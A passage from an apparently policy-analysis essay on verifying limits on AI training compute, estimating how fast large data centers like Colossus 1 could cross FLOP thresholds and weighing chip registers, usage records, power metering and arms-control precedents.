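$$5.46 \times 10^{20} \times 0.30 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27} \text{ operations}.$$

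The site would pass $10^{26}$, the threshold in California's law, after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{5.46 \times 10^{20} \times 0.30} \approx 610{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 7 \text{ days}.$$

Other assumptions about utilisation don't change the conclusion. The site needs about four days at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, and 19 days at the 11% reported for SpaceX's chips. These times are shorter than the earlier estimates for H100-class chips partly because those estimates used the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak.

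The same calculation gives the smallest site that could reach a limit within 90 days, though outsiders might not know that such a site exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e (about 10 MW) if nobody hides them. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

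| Limit on a training run | Smallest site that reaches it in 90 days | Time at a site like Colossus 1 | Could outsiders find the smallest site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 21,700 H100e | 7 days | Probably |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2,170 H100e | 17 hours | Often not |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 217 H100e | 1.7 hours | Very unlikely |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, whose image classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could stay hidden if the owner tries to conceal them.

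Most very large sites could cross the thresholds in current laws within days or weeks if their chips and network suit training. Capacity shows what such a site could train, but not whether it has trained anything.

### The case for capacity alone

Capacity changes far more slowly than use. Among the sites that Epoch AI had followed by late 2025, reaching 1 GW of facility power took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, but an operator can move a GPU cluster from serving to training in about an hour. Someone who bought a satellite image every three months would see a new gigawatt campus at several stages of construction, but could miss many changes in how an existing one was used.

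A site's power and cooling change more slowly than its computing capacity. As calculated earlier, new chips could raise the capacity of Colossus 1 by about half without extra power, and possibly without visible work outside. A regulator could account for this by asking owners to report new chips, or by assuming that every site has the most efficient chips on the market. The second option needs no cooperation, but it would overstate the capacity of older sites.

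Capacity also doesn't depend on what the operator says it is doing or on how a law defines training. A capacity rule would fully cover a site that only generates rollouts and a site that runs a smaller model for longer to match a larger model, while a rule that counts only weight updates would miss both.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two treaty proposals that already include limits of this kind. *A Narrow Path* would cap processing speed at $10^{19}$ FLOP per second (about 5,000 H100s at 8-bit precision) and require a licence from $10^{17}$ (about 50 H100s). *Keep the Future Human* would set the cap at $10^{20}$ (about 50,000 H100s) and require a licence from $10^{18}$ (about 500 H100s).

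### The case against

If ceilings like these applied to whole sites, Colossus 1 would have more than five times the capacity allowed by the higher one, although its tenant said it would use the site to serve customers. A reporting duty is much less burdensome than a ban, but it too would cover many sites that never train a large model. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for facilities of 20 to 30 MW, probably for inference. These could hold about 24,000 to 36,000 H100e if all the power went to racks of B200s, which is enough to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days.

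Peak arithmetic also leaves out memory and networking. A hall of Groq 3 LPUs, which can't pretrain a large model, could have the same H100e as a hall of GPUs. The draft by Scher and colleagues also counts memory, but its rules cover any cluster whose arithmetic or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, so counting memory doesn't exempt the LPU hall.

A rule that covers only sites above a certain size also misses computing spread over smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and uses 20 data centers with 5,000 each. A register that began at 21,700 H100e would list none of them. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily accept a 30% cost increase from splitting the run this way. Even with that loss, the 20 sites could together do about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500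 American homes.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, while non-AI work used more than 80% of data-center electricity in 2024, when the two wrote their report. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report repeats the advice. A register of chips by owner could show the total number of chips at the 20 small sites, wherever they were.

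A chip register would still have gaps, because many chips left the factory before anyone kept one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, that million would have more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1.

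The most serious objection to tracking capacity is that it can show a site kept to a training limit only if the site was too small to break it. A site with 1,000 H100e would need more than five years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP at 30% utilisation, so inspectors could leave it alone unless it worked with other sites. For Colossus 1, the figure of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations is the same whether the tenant trained a dozen large models or none. Capacity is a good way to choose which sites to examine, but inspectors need other information to find out what those sites did.

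### Adding information about use

A regulator could combine capacity with five other kinds of information. The readiness column is based on the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* for the methods that paper covers.

| Added to capacity | What it needs | Who would see what | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | A register of clusters and a definition of training | The regulator sees the chips, their location and the operator's own account | Registers are near-term; checking the account is harder |
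| Notice of a change | An agreed size of change that operators must announce | The regulator sees plans before they start | Needs a legal duty but no new technology |
| Records of users | Identity checks and billing data | The cloud company sees customers and chip-hours; the regulator sees reports | Billing data exist; identity checks are near-term |
| Conversion time | Chip types, network layout and site visits | Inspectors see equipment but not code | Inspections are possible now |
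| Measurement of the work | Meters, network taps, features on chips or access to code | Ranges from power readings to the code itself | Usable with willing operators; unproven against states |

The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list the location of every cluster above 16 H100e, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it every 90 days. In that time, a site like Colossus 1 could finish twelve runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP one after another, so the register can't replace the continuous checks in the same draft.

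Checking that the chips are at their registered locations may be fairly cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method in which trusted servers send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

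Checking declared use is much harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing between training and inference among what can be verified now or in the near future. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, predicts that verifying only a total of this kind would not be enough.

The arithmetic supports the forum post, because a large run can fit within a 5% training share, as it could on the hypothetical campus. At Colossus 1, 5% of the chips would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in under five months. A declared share helps an agreement that limits large training runs only if inspectors can measure it to within a few percent or less, or if the operator lists each job.

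### Notice before a change

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. This wouldn't reveal a switch from serving to training, because the chips stay where they are. To cover such a switch, the draft would require a report before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The report would include the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff could study the code and data under supervision, but inspectors could not take any data out of the building.

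A national regulator could ask for less, such as a notice whenever a site's training share is about to cross a set threshold. The share would have to be averaged over weeks, because otherwise an operator with a daily cycle like DeepSeek's might have to file twice a day.

The duty to give notice helps even though an operator who means to cheat won't comply, because inspectors who found an unannounced training job would not have to prove that it was large enough to break the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) similarly says that an agreement can define a country's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

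### Who uses the chips

A regulator that knows who uses each site can add up one developer's computing across many sites. Cloud companies already have most of the data needed to do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings to trigger at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not have to look at the customer's data or code, and the regulator might need to see only the warnings. The main gap is computing done on hardware that developers own.

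Without such records, outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity better than its use of any one site. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on the power the company had disclosed, and at 1.64 million based on its spending. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

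The lease of Colossus 1 showed that knowing who uses a site isn't enough to tell whether it is used for training or inference, but a new tenant is a good reason to look at the site again.

### How long a site would take to break a limit

Conversion time, the $\tau$ of the earlier sections, turns a capacity estimate into a warning time. If a run may use at most $L$ FLOP, the site's peak rate is $C$ and its utilisation in training is $u$, the shortest time in which the operator could break the limit is

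$$T = \tau + \frac{L}{uC}.$$

For a GPU site like Colossus 1 with a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, $\tau$ is a few hours and $T$ is about a week. If a site of the same capacity first needed six months of work on its network, $T$ would be about six months and a week. An inspector could visit the second site every few months, while the first would need checks every few days or continuous measurement. This inspection schedule accounts for the hardware differences between the sites and doesn't require knowing what either one is currently doing.

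The operator may not have to convert the whole facility, though. A tenth of Colossus 1 could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 71 days, so inspectors should calculate $T$ for the part that is easiest to convert. They would need to know which chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between accelerators, which could help verify this and, if the rules required it, limit how many chips an operator can connect. Inspectors who rely on the existing layout instead would have to make sure nobody adds cables between visits.

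### Measuring the work inside

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking what operators declare and finding what they leave out. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence about large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months. Three are technical: security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work.

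With sensors, for example, inspectors would estimate from the power draw how much work the chips had done. They would then rerun samples of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the declared work accounts for the total. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could overstate this repetition and use the difference for hidden work.

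Power readings alone reveal little about the operator's secrets, but they are easy to fake. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% slower. They suggest letting an inspector read the code of an approved inference job once and record the job's power draw. After that, the inspector would see only power readings and compare them with the record. The record would presumably need updating whenever the operator changed the model or the serving software.

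*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the check at the link between the data center and the outside world instead of on individual chips or servers, so inspectors would have far fewer devices to protect. Rollouts sent to a trainer elsewhere would also have to pass through that link, but inspectors might still be unable to tell them apart from answers to customers.

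How soon any of this could work depends on how much the operator cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative cloud environments, but accuracy was much lower on disguised jobs in the telemetry study described earlier. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that checking data-center AI appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one scheme, that means installing special hardware and building a data center that both sides have verified.

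Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner because they need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large secret training run would need many skilled staff, but a single engineer might be able to move a few thousand chips from serving to training.

### What carries over from nuclear and chemical treaties

Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and countries have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft borrows the convention's challenge inspections, which let a country demand a check at a site it suspects. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, provides a precedent for a numerical limit.

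*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping by which the IAEA tracks declared material through each facility. The comparison works for chips that go missing but not for chips that stay in place, because a month of training leaves a chip unchanged and an inspector who counts every serial number will find nothing wrong. The register would have to account for chip-hours, which nobody can count afterwards without a reliable log. The IAEA can also take environmental samples, but training a model leaves no comparable residue.

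The paper's comparison of security standards is more useful. It argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is closer to how the IAEA works. This would lower the technical demands considerably, but it helps only if other countries can respond after they learn of the tampering, and with computing they may have very little time.

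The chemical comparison has a different weakness. Owners destroyed most of the 97 declared production sites, and inspectors verified the destruction. An AI site under the proposed treaty would keep serving customers on chips that could also be used for training, so inspectors would have to keep inspecting it indefinitely.

Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place could make breakout, in which a country openly rushes to build a banned system, dangerously quick. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could make breakout take a decade or more, but would also end the permitted uses. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and enforcement. Their draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but a site like Colossus 1 could exceed the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in less than two hours.
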